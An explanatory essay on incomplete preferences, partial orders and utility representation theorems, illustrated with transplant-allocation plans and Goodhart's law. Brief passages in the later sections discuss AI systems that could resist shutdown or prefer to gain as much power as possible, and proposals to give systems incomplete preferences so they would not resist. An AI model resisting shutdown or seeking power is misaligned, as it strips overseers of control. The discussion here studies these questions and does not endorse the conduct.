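# Incomplete preferences and partial orders: targets that no single number represents

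## Preferences, scores and proxies: the background

A preference is a comparison in which a person or group judges one option to be better than another. Economics, decision theory and much of artificial intelligence (AI) turn these comparisons into a score, one number for each option, and then look for the option with the highest number. This works only if the comparisons have a certain structure. Preferences are incomplete when, for some pairs of options, neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Mathematicians call a consistent ranking with such gaps a partial order, and no score can reproduce it exactly.

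The target is what someone really wants from a decision or a machine. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers who try to make AI systems act on human values usually treat the target as a utility or reward function that a machine can learn and then maximise. To train a language model, for instance, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then fit a reward function to their choices. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that the person comparing the answers normally has to pick one. She cannot say that the two are incomparable to her, so the data show a complete ranking whether or not she has one.

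### Four verdicts on a pair

A preference relation specifies which options are at least as good as which others. For any pair, A and B, there are four possible verdicts, depending on whether A is at least as good as B and whether B is at least as good as A.

| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A is better |
| No | Yes | A is worse |
| Yes | Yes | A and B are equally good |
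| No | No | A and B are incomparable |

A traveller who cares only about price finds a £20 ticket better than a £30 one and two £20 tickets equally good. Her preferences are complete because, for any two tickets, she either prefers one or finds them equally good. Many sensible choices don't require complete preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person choosing among five objects who knows that she prefers one of them to all the others, and so has no reason to rank the other four.

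Preferences are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, should like tea at least as much as cocoa.

A partial order keeps transitivity and drops the demand for completeness. Take a shopper who wants more apples and more oranges but has no view on how many of one make up for losing one of the other. She prefers three apples and four oranges to two apples and four oranges. Between three apples and four oranges on one side and one apple and seven oranges on the other, she has no ranking. (Strictly, an order of this kind that also lets two different options tie is a preorder, but the looser name is common.)

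A utility function u gives each option a real number such that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A is at least as good as B. For the traveller, minus the price works, and so does minus the square of the price, since only the order of the numbers matters. No utility function exists for the shopper, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the function could never give the verdict in the bottom row. Completeness and transitivity are therefore the first of the axioms from which utility theory derives its functions.

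Whether the two baskets are comparable depends on the shopper. For a shopper who is willing to trade apples for oranges at a steady rate, they are. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes the general point that incomparability holds between options, not between the aims they serve. Having several aims makes incomparability possible but does not guarantee it.

### The small improvement test

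A person who finds two options equally good and a person who finds them incomparable look the same from the outside, because neither expresses a preference. Philosophers and decision theorists tell the two apart by slightly improving one of the options.

Suppose that neither A nor B is better than the other, and let A+ be a little better than A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would, by transitivity, also be better than B. So if A+ is not better than B, A and B are not equally good and must therefore be incomparable. The traveller's two £20 tickets pass this test for equality, because she takes whichever one becomes a pound cheaper. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. Slightly improving the legal career does not make it seem better than the musical one. According to the Stanford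 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the idea is older than Raz's example. The statistician Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and in 1958 R. Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946). It describes a pupil whose elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and who wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French Forces in England. But his mother lived alone with him and for him, and she would despair if he left. Staying would certainly help one person, while leaving would serve a whole nation, but perhaps to no effect, since he might get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office.

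Sartre found that none of the guides the student might consult decided the matter, and his own reply was "You are free, therefore choose". Christian teaching commands love of one's neighbour but doesn't say whether the mother or the fellow fighter has the greater claim. Kant's rule against treating people merely as means counts against both courses. The student can't decide by the strength of his feeling for his mother, because only staying with her would prove how strong it is. Asking for advice doesn't help either, since he more or less chooses the answer when he chooses the adviser.

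Wang applies the small improvement test to this student. Even if the student could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought, he would still have no preference, so the two options were not equally good to begin with.

On a rival reading, one course is better or the two are exactly equal, and the student merely cannot tell which. Sartre's account gives this reading some support, because the student might get stuck in a Spanish camp or end up filling in forms in an office. Wang replies that the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly what he would achieve in England and how his mother would fare. That seems right to most philosophers who work on the subject, but it is an appeal to intuition, and those who attribute all such hardness to ignorance do not share it.

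Others think the problem is that "better than" may be vague. It is neither true nor false that a borderline bald man is bald, and "better than" may have borderline cases of the same sort. The small improvement test requires that it be plainly false that A+ is better than B, but if "better than" is vague, whether A+ is better may be indeterminate. *The small improvement argument* (2008) and Gustafsson (2013) both raise this objection. It is serious, but it shows only that the test cannot rule out vagueness. The most influential argument that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability comes from the philosopher John Broome, and it depends on a disputed principle about comparative words. Gustafsson offers a counterexample to that principle too.

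The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that the test rules out equality but argues that a positive relation still holds between the two options. In her example, Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared in creativity, but neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. She calls them "on a par". Chang and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore use "incomparable" only for a narrower class of cases. In the table above, pairs on a par still belong in the bottom row, because neither option is at least as good as the other.

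The dispute has limited importance for anyone who wants to write down a score. If the student is only ignorant, a complete ranking exists, and enough reflection or evidence might uncover it. If his values are vague, several complete rankings fit them equally well, and whoever writes the score has to pick one without a reason. If the options are truly incomparable, the score adds a ranking that did not exist.

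### Five plans for a transplant service

For example, a transplant service might be choosing among five plans, each with one score for the lives it saves and another for how fairly it treats patients. Higher is better on both.

| Plan | Lives | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 |
| P+ | 10 | 1 |
| Q | 4 | 4 |
| R | 0 | 10 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the service ranks the plans by Pareto dominance alone. One plan then beats another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The five plans form ten pairs, and dominance ranks only two of them. P+ beats P because it matches P on lives and is fairer, and Q beats D on both criteria. The other eight pairs are incomparable.

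Three plans, P+, Q and R, are maximal, which means that no available plan is preferred to them. A maximal plan need not be preferred to the others. P+ is not preferred to Q or R, or even to D, which is less fair than Q and saves fewer lives. The example also includes the small improvement test. Neither P nor Q is preferred to the other. If they were equally good, P+, which is slightly better than P, would be preferred to Q. It is not, so P and Q are not equally good.

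Dominance is a very cautious standard. Wang observes that it would leave preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake unranked. A real service would surely trade fairness for lives at some rates, and so would rank more than two pairs. But it need not have a view on every rate, and transplant policy shows how hard it is to agree on a single rate.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the organ allocation rules in the United States, treats the greatest overall benefit and the fair distribution of benefits as separate ethical principles, but it combines its criteria for allocating lungs into a single score per patient. *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* reports how people weighted the criteria when OPTN was designing that score in 2020. The transplant community gave survival after the operation 19.4% of the weight,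 while the responsible committee at first gave it 9.9%. The corresponding figures for urgency on the waiting list were 17.9% and 27.7%.

According to *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, the patients with the most points have the highest priority for each organ offer. HRSA announced that the network's board changed the weights in a 2026 emergency action, to make placement more efficient and cut the distance that donor lungs travel. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group, protested in *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* that the change took points from height, antibody levels and blood type, all of which can make a matching lung hard to find, and that the medical experts on the lung committee had unanimously opposed it. Each set of weights produced a different full ranking of patients.

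In a study of liver allocation that Wang describes, Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of possible policies and recorded deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances for each. They discarded the policies that others dominated but left the choice among the rest to the policy community.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The people in charge often cannot measure the target, or cannot agree on it, so they optimise a substitute score called a proxy. For years, overseers in the United States judged transplant centres by how many patients and transplanted organs survived the first year after the operation. This measure is reasonable, but it leaves out everyone who dies waiting for a transplant, and a centre can protect its figures by turning down organs that carry some risk.

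Sharif (2022), in *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior*, argues that pressure to meet such benchmarks biases centres against accepting risk. He reviews a study of 9,628 American heart transplant candidates. Where a centre's acceptance rate was 10% higher, deaths on the waiting list were 27% lower, and results five years after transplant were no worse. *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes* likewise suggests that the focus on short-term survival may explain centres' reluctance to use less than ideal kidneys. These associations do not prove that the benchmarks caused the refusals. In December 2021, the overseers added deaths before transplant and the rate at which centres accept offers to their measures.

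This kind of trouble goes by the name of Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, once Chief Adviser to the Bank of England. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, he observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. (Her "target" is the thing people aim at, which is the proxy, and not the thing they really want.)

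Goodhart's law is a warning rather than a proven result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a positive correlation between proxy and target does not show that maximising one maximises the other, but also that not every proxy becomes harmful. Researchers use formal models to try to identify when a proxy will cause harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), for example, separates cases where further optimisation becomes useless from those where it does damage.

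Saying that a proxy does damage assumes that the target ranks some outcomes as worse than others. Suppose the transplant service uses lives saved as its proxy and moves from Q to P. Lives saved rise from 4 to 10 and fairness falls from 4 to 0. P and Q are incomparable in the service's own partial order, so that order doesn't settle whether the move made things worse. But the proxy also gives P and P+ the same score, and the service clearly makes a mistake if it chooses P when P+ is available.

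### What a single number cannot hold

Unranked pairs are one of three features that can prevent a single number from representing a target. The others are cycles and priorities that no finite trade-off can offset.

Preferences can form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and she sees no difference in quality between their green balls or between their blue balls. Similarly, she prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. She has a preference between every two boxes, but no utility function can represent her preferences, because it would need u(1) > u(2) > u(3) > u(1), which is impossible.

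Absolute priorities can be complete and free of cycles, but a single number still can't always represent them. The philosopher James Griffin used "trumping" for cases where any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another. Benavoli and colleagues want such a priority in AI systems, so that an instruction to shut down outranks any gain from carrying on with the task. If the transplant service put lives first in this way and used fairness only to break ties, its order would be P+, P, Q, D, R, and the numbers 5 to 1 would represent it. But if the fairness mark could grow without limit, no fixed exchange rate between the two marks would always put lives first, and if both marks could take any real value, no utility function would reproduce the order.

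People still assign scores to targets that no single number represents, because they have to choose a plan, order a waiting list or train a model. What do they lose by doing so?

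## What the utility representation theorems prove

Representation theorems start from conditions on preferences, called axioms, and prove that some assignment of numbers reproduces the preferences exactly. The easiest of these theorems applies when there are finitely many options and the target is complete and transitive. Scoring each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself, then gives a utility function.

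### Scoring by counting

If the transplant service puts lives first and uses fairness only to break ties, the recipe gives its five plans the numbers 5 to 1, as before. P+ gets 5 because it is at least as good as all five plans, and R gets 1 because it is at least as good as only itself.

The recipe always works. If A is better than B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as every option that B is at least as good as, so every option that counts toward B's score also counts toward A's. A itself counts toward A's score but not B's, so A's score is higher by at least one. If A and B are equally good, then by transitivity the same options count toward both scores, so the scores are equal. By completeness, any two options are either equally good or one is better than the other, so a higher score always means a better option and equal scores always mean equally good ones.

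If the service ranks the plans by Pareto dominance alone, the recipe gives these scores:

| Plan | At least as good as | Score |
|---|---|---|
| P+ | P+, P | 2 |
| Q | Q, D | 2 |
| P | P | 1 |
| R | R | 1 |
| D | D | 1 |

The scores correctly order the two pairs ranked by dominance, because that half of the proof needs only transitivity. The other eight pairs are incomparable, but the scores add comparisons that do not come from the service. P+ scores higher than R and D, Q scores higher than P and R, and the remaining four pairs have equal scores.

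Adding options can also change the verdicts. Suppose someone proposes two more plans that save no lives, with fairness marks of 9 and 8. R dominates both, so its score rises to 3 and it overtakes P+ and Q, although nobody has changed their mind about R. If the target were complete and transitive, new options might change the scores, but the old options would keep their order because the proof would apply to the longer menu too.

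A strict monotone is a score that gives the better of two options a higher number, however it scores incomparable pairs. *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) proves that transitive preferences have a strict monotone whenever the set of options is finite or countable, meaning that the options can be numbered first, second, third and so on. But an option with a higher score isn't necessarily better, because the two options may be incomparable. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) argues that representing incomplete preferences with one function either discards information or forces an arbitrary aggregation. The scores in the table above have both problems, since they add eight verdicts and don't show which two the service actually holds.

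### Infinitely many options

Counting fails when an option is better than infinitely many others. Dean's lecture notes, *Utility Maximization 2*, give another method that works if the options are countable. The method goes through a list of the options and gives each new one a number that places it correctly among the earlier ones: above them all, below them all, level with one of them, or between two. A suitable number always exists because there is another number between any two. Every option appears somewhere on the list, so every pair eventually gets numbers in the right order.

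Quantities such as money or waiting time can in principle take any real value, and no list contains all the real numbers. Completeness and transitivity are then no longer enough to guarantee a utility function, so economists usually add continuity. Roughly, continuity means that someone who strictly prefers one option to another will still prefer it after very small changes to either. More precisely, if one sequence of options converges to A, another converges to B, and each option in the first sequence is at least as good as the corresponding option in the second, then A is at least as good as B.

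In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over bundles of real-valued quantities have a continuous utility function. Dean proves a simpler version for sets of bundles that include every mixture of their members, and does not show that the function is continuous.

His proof begins by showing that if A is better than B, some bundle lies strictly between them in preference. If none did, the midpoint of the line from A to B would be at least as good as A or no better than B. In the first case the midpoint replaces A, in the second it replaces B, and the step is repeated. The two ends converge to a single bundle, which by continuity is both at least as good as A and no better than B. B would then be at least as good as A, which contradicts the assumption that A is better.

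The rest of the proof uses a countable set of bundles that includes some arbitrarily close to every bundle, such as the set of bundles whose quantities are all fractions. The recipe for lists can assign these bundles numbers between −1 and 1. Every bundle then gets the smallest number that is not below the number of any listed bundle it is at least as good as. If A is better than B, two listed bundles with different numbers rank between them, so A gets the higher number.

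### A complete ranking with no utility function

The result can fail without continuity, as it does for lexicographic preferences, where the first criterion decides and the second only breaks ties. If each option is a pair of real numbers, then (a, b) is at least as good as (c, d) when a > c, or when a = c and b ≥ d.

These preferences are complete because we can compare any two pairs by their first numbers or, if those are equal, by their second numbers. They are also transitive. Suppose pair A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C. Then the first numbers never increase from A to B to C. If A's first number is larger than C's, A is better than C. Otherwise all three first numbers are equal, so the second numbers never increase either, and A is at least as good as C.

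Yet no utility function exists. *Chapter 1, Consumer Theory* refers readers to a footnote in Debreu's 1954 paper for the proof, and Dean's version is short. Suppose there were a utility function u.

1. For every real number a, the option (a, 2) is better than (a, 1), so u(a, 2) > u(a, 1). Each value of a therefore has its own interval of numbers, running from u(a, 1) to u(a, 2).
2. If b is larger than a, then (b, 1) is better than (a, 2), so the interval for b lies entirely above the interval for a. No two intervals overlap.
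3. Every interval contains a rational number, that is, a fraction of whole numbers. Since the intervals do not overlap, different values of a get different rational numbers.
4. There would then be at least as many rational numbers as real numbers. But the rationals are countable and the reals are not, so u cannot exist.

These preferences are not continuous. The option (10 + 1/n, 0) is better than (10, 5) for every n, but as n grows it approaches (10, 0), which is worse than (10, 5).

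Continuity is sufficient for a utility function but not necessary. Fishburn shows that a utility function exists exactly when preferences are complete and transitive and there is a countable set of options such that, whenever A is better than B, some member of the set ranks between them or ties with one of them. He admits that this condition has no simple intuitive meaning. It can fail even with a single good. His example ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by absolute value, with ties going to the positive number. This is a lexicographic order, with absolute value as the first criterion and sign as the second.

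*Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* argues that finance researchers do not know these results well enough. It criticises the economists Eugene Fama and Merton Miller for claiming that completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function over bundles of real quantities.

The lexicographic counterexample has little practical importance for a transplant service, because lives come in whole numbers. If L is the number of lives saved and f is a fairness mark of zero or more, the formula L + f/(1 + f) always puts lives first, because the fraction stays below 1. The counterexample requires a first criterion with uncountably many values, but when preferences are incomplete, two incomparable options are enough to rule out a utility function.

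### Adding chance

So far the numbers express only an order. A score of 4 against 2 does not mean twice as good, or even better by a wide margin. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get more informative numbers by asking about lotteries, which give each possible outcome a stated probability. Their theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness, as before, but now for every two lotteries.
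- Transitivity, likewise for lotteries.
- Continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse than B.
- Independence. If A is better than B, then any chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

If preferences satisfy all four, each outcome x has a utility u(x) such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a lottery that gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

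p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The continuity axiom here concerns probabilities, and it rules out absolute priorities. Fishburn imagines a choice between one dollar for certain and a gamble that pays two dollars unless a fair coin lands heads n times in a row, in which case the gambler is executed. Someone who refuses the gamble for every n violates the axiom. With 100 tosses, the chance of death is already below one in 10³⁰. An AI system also violates the axiom if no gain, at any odds, could outweigh obeying an instruction to shut down.

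The independence axiom produces the averaging, and people often violate it. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, which Fishburn discusses, many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people may prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $500,000 removed from both sides, so under independence their preference should not switch. Allais thought this counted against the axiom, while Leonard Savage thought many people would want to revise their choices once they saw the conflict.

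### How the number is built

Suppose a woman likes tea best, cocoa next and coffee least. We can give tea a utility of 1 and coffee a utility of 0. To find cocoa's utility, we offer her a choice between a cup of cocoa and a lottery between tea and coffee, and vary the chance of tea. If she finds the two equally good when the chance of tea is 60%, cocoa has a utility of 0.6.

The axioms guarantee that there is exactly one such point. As the chance of tea rises from zero to one, the lottery goes from worse than cocoa to better. Independence implies that every increase in the chance of tea improves the lottery, so it can't be equally good as cocoa at two different points. Continuity rules out a jump from worse to better. Completeness rules out a range in the middle where she doesn't rank the lottery against cocoa.

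The same numbers then determine what she should choose in cases she has not yet faced. Suppose she can have either a coin toss between cocoa and coffee or a lottery with a 40% chance of tea and a 60% chance of coffee. Cocoa is as good to her as a 60% chance of tea, so the coin toss is as good as a 30% chance of tea. Its expected utility is half of 0.6, or 0.3. The lottery's is 0.4, so she should prefer the lottery.

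The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. If u is a utility function of this kind, so is au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and Fishburn proves that there are no others. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are related in the same way. Squaring the utilities would preserve their order but misrepresent preferences involving gambles. It would lower cocoa from 0.6 to 0.36, so a coin toss between tea and coffee, with utility 0.5, would wrongly rank above cocoa.

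*Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the theorem uses one number per outcome to encode every preference among lotteries, even though there are uncountably many lotteries over just two outcomes. Savage later proved a similar theorem that does not start from known probabilities. If preferences among acts with uncertain results satisfy his axioms, they determine both the utilities and the probabilities.

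### Completeness is a premise

Conversely, any preferences that a utility function represents must be complete and transitive, because the order of the real numbers is both. Likewise, anyone who always picks the lottery with the highest expected utility satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem proves that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when some expected utility represents them. It gives no reason to think that anyone's preferences do or should satisfy the axioms. Arguing that rational people have complete preferences because they maximise utility assumes the conclusion, so completeness needs a separate defence. The best-known attempt uses the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off for certain.

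The completeness premise can be hard to spot when it appears under another name. Fishburn takes "better than" as his basic notion and defines indifference as the absence of a preference either way, which makes incomparable options count as indifferent and completeness seem automatic. The premise enters through his axiom of negative transitivity: if A is better than B, then for any third option C, either A is better than C or C is better than B.

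Fishburn shows how the axiom can fail. Someone deciding how much to spend on a project thinks that about $1,000 would be best. She prefers $955 to $950, but has no sure preference between either of them and $1,080. This is an instance of the small improvement test, which identifies exactly the cases that the axiom excludes.

### Doubts and defences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern questioned the completeness axiom. They thought it might be more realistic to allow for someone who neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally desirable, and they treated how often this happens as a question of fact. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that von Neumann and Morgenstern called it "very dubious" whether the idealisation was appropriate or even convenient. They kept the axiom partly because the alternative,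 a utility with several dimensions, seemed more complicated and less satisfactory.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, accepted the other axioms as standards for a rational person, even though people violate them, but found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". A person might have to rank situations that she will never face, or that are too complex for her to judge. She might also have only rough preferences. For example, she may prefer cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the lottery if the chances are reversed, but be unwilling to name the probability at which the two are equally good. Aumann asked whether it is rational to force her to decide. If there is no such probability, the construction of her utility for cocoa fails, because it needs a single probability and she has only a range.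 He showed that much of the theory holds without the axiom, except that one option can then have a higher utility than another without her preferring it.

One defence of a single score is that it is a model, and models simplify. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility with heat. Before there were thermometers, people had only a vague sense of warmer and colder, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that heat could not be measured. The comparison is a fair warning against giving up on numbers too early. But it hardly shows that one number will be enough for preferences, because, as they also noted, the theory of heat ended up with two numbers, temperature and quantity of heat.

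Von Neumann and Morgenstern had a sharper reply to the economists of their day, many of whom distrusted numerical utility and preferred to draw indifference curves, which join bundles that a consumer finds equally good. That method also assumes completeness, so anyone who accepted it could not object to completeness in the new theory. The remaining assumptions, about lotteries, seemed less doubtful to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Their reply answers those economists but gives no reason to accept completeness.

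A different defence gives up the claim that the axioms describe real people and applies them to an idealised chooser. Someone with unlimited time and perfect reasoning would find no comparison too complex, and could work out her preferences about situations she will never face. That answers part of Aumann's case, but not the part about rough preferences, unless more thought would always make them precise. The case of Sartre's student gives reason to doubt that it would. Whether an ideal reasoner would have complete preferences depends on whether the gaps come from limited thinking or from the values themselves, and no representation theorem shows which.

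### Use in arguments about AI

Some people in AI safety use the theorems to predict what advanced AI systems will be like. In outline, they argue that a capable system will avoid wasting its resources, that preferences which violate the axioms lead to such waste, and that the system will therefore behave as if it maximised expected utility. Results used this way are often called coherence theorems. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* counts representation theorems as coherence theorems only on a loose definition, which covers any result with conclusions about rationality axioms and expected utility.

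The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem supports only the step from the axioms to expected utility. It involves no trades, losses or exploiters, so it cannot show that an agent without a utility function will waste anything. People discussing AI online sometimes cite the theorem as proof that such an agent can be exploited. The step from violated axioms to waste needs a separate argument, which is most open to dispute when the violated axiom is completeness.

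If a system satisfies every axiom, the theorem guarantees that some utility function fits its preferences, but not that the system contains or computes one. The axioms also don't restrict which outcomes the system prefers. A system could satisfy them all and most prefer to gain as much power as possible, or to switch itself off.

A reward function assigns each answer a number, so it would rank every pair of answers even if people could call some pairs incomparable. Its complete ranking is therefore no evidence that the people had complete preferences. Some researchers want to give AI systems incomplete preferences on purpose, hoping that the systems will not resist being shut down. The representation theorems do not rule this out, because such a system would not satisfy their premises.

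## Representations that use more than one number

A multi-utility representation records incomparable options by using a set of functions, each of which gives every option a number. Option A is at least as good as option B exactly when every function gives A at least as high a number as B. The two are incomparable when one function gives A the higher number and another gives B the higher number. A single function cannot represent incomparable options, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

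Two functions, the lives mark and the fairness mark, are enough to represent the transplant service's ranking of its five plans by Pareto dominance. Together they put P+ above P and Q above D. They disagree about each of the other eight pairs, so those pairs stay unranked. Unlike the counting score, the two marks together represent the ranking exactly.

Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, describes several ways to interpret the functions. They may represent different people who must all agree, or the different things a car buyer cares about, such as price and safety. They may also represent tastes that a person thinks she might have in future.

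### Every partial order has such a set

If any set of functions will do, the theorem needs no conditions beyond those that define a partial order. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, cover this general case, and Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2022), in *The classification of preordered spaces in terms of monotones*, write out the functions. There is one function for each option X. It gives 1 to every option that is at least as good as X and 0 to all the others. For the five plans under dominance, the functions are:

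| Plan | At least as good as P? | As P+? | As Q? | As R? | As D? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P+ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To see that this always works, first suppose A is at least as good as B. By transitivity, A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A has a 1 wherever B does. Conversely, suppose A has a 1 wherever B does. B has a 1 in its own column, because every option is at least as good as itself. So A has a 1 there too, which means A is at least as good as B.

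The theorem is so general because the table only restates the preference relation as a list of yes-or-no answers. Adding up each row gives the counting score, which records how many 1s the row has but not which columns they are in.

Economists usually want the functions to be continuous, so that a tiny change in an option cannot make its scores jump, or at least semicontinuous, which allows jumps in one direction only. This requires conditions that Evren and Ok call "surprisingly weak", except when the set of functions must be finite. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, had already proved results on continuous and semicontinuous utilities that are vectors, or lists of numbers, but only for preferences that are "not too incomplete". Aryal leaves out this restriction and credits Ok with a result for every transitive relation that meets weak continuity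 conditions.

### How many scores an order needs

The dimension of an order is the smallest number of functions that can represent it. The five plans under dominance have dimension two, because one function cannot represent an incomparable pair and the two marks are enough.

Some very small partial orders need three scores. Candeal (2024) gives an example with six options in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*. In a version retold with fruit, a shopper can have an apple, an orange, a pear, or any two of the three. She prefers each pair to either fruit in it and has no other preferences. Three scores represent this order: the numbers of apples, oranges and pears.

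Two scores are not enough. The apple is incomparable to the orange and pear together, so some score must put the apple above them. Otherwise every score would put the two together at least as high as the apple, which would make them at least as good. For the same reason, some score must put the orange above the apple and pear together, and some score must put the pear above the apple and orange together. No single score can meet two of these requirements. Suppose, for example, that one score met the first two. It must put the orange and pear together at least as high as the orange alone, so it would put the apple above the orange. It must also put the apple and pear together at least as high as the apple alone, so it would put the orange above the apple, which is a contradiction.

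The same argument shows that some orders need infinitely many scores. One example has an endless list of fruits, with two baskets for each. One basket holds only that fruit, and the other holds every fruit except that one. The shopper prefers each basket of the second kind to any basket holding just one of its fruits, and has no other preferences. Each fruit then needs its own score, so no finite number of scores is enough. Candeal proves this for an order with the same structure, whose options can be numbered first, second, third and so on.

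An older definition of dimension, which the mathematicians Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller introduced in 1941, counts complete rankings instead of functions. It asks for the smallest number of complete rankings, without ties, that agree on exactly the pairs that the order ranks. For the five plans, two rankings are enough:

- By lives, with fairness breaking ties: P+, P, Q, D, R.
- By fairness, with lives breaking ties: R, Q, D, P+, P.

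They agree only that P+ is better than P and that Q is better than D. Candeal proves that when the set of options is countable, finitely many functions can represent an order if and only if the order consists of the comparisons on which some finite set of complete rankings agree. For uncountable sets, he also requires that some countable set of options separate the rest.

With uncountably many options, the dimensions under the two definitions can differ greatly. Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2022), in *On a geometrical notion of dimension for partially ordered sets*, give the example of the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers. It is a complete ranking, so its dimension under the older definition is one. But no single utility function can represent it, and neither can any countable set of functions.

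Finding the dimension of an order can be hard. Fast methods exist for checking whether two scores are enough, but Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that the problem is NP-complete for three or any larger fixed number, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. This matters to anyone deciding how many scores a machine should learn from comparisons.

### Majorization

Mathematicians know the exact dimension of one important family of orders, majorization, which ranks probability distributions by how evenly they spread the chances. Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2022), in *Majorization requires infinitely many second laws*, explain it with the example of a casino owner choosing a new game. Gamblers bet on one or more of the possible outcomes and win if one of those outcomes comes up. The owner wants their chance of winning to be low, however many outcomes they bet on. So the owner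 finds one game at least as good as another when, for every i smaller than the number of outcomes, its i most likely outcomes have a total probability no higher than that of the other game's i most likely outcomes.

Take two games with three outcomes:

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Best chance betting on one outcome | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Best chance betting on two outcomes | 5/6 | 1 |

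The second game is safer for the owner against gamblers who bet on one outcome, and the first is safer against those who bet on two, so the games are incomparable.

The definition uses one fewer function than there are outcomes, and Hack and colleagues prove that no smaller set is enough. A game with six outcomes therefore needs five functions.

People often measure uncertainty with a single number instead, the Shannon entropy. It is about 1.25 bits for the first game and exactly 1 bit for the second, so it ranks the first as more uncertain. This extra ranking can be wrong. Hack and colleagues describe a box with three compartments, with half of a gas in the first and half in the second. If entropy alone determined how the gas could spread once the walls were removed, the gas could move to a state with two thirds of it in the first compartment, because that state has higher entropy. Diffusion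 does not concentrate a gas in this way. Majorization does not rank the two states, so it rules out this change, although Hack and colleagues add that it does not describe diffusion perfectly either.

The number of functions needed also depends on whether each one must change with every improvement. The casino owner's functions may not, since a game may become safer against bets on two outcomes while the best bet on one outcome is still as likely to win. If every function must improve whenever the game does, as physicists expect of entropy, no finite set represents majorization with three or more outcomes.

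### Expected utility without completeness

The results so far concern only the order of the options. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved a counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for lotteries that drops completeness but keeps transitivity, independence and a continuity condition. Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. The possible outcomes must form a compact metric space, such as any finite set of outcomes or all sums of money from zero to a million dollars.

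Suppose the woman who likes tea best, cocoa next and coffee least can choose between cocoa and a lottery that gives her either tea or coffee. She prefers cocoa if the chance of tea is 40% or less, prefers the lottery if it is 70% or more, and has no ranking in between. No single number for cocoa fits these preferences, but two utility functions together do. Both give tea 1 and coffee 0, but one gives cocoa 0.4 and the other 0.7.

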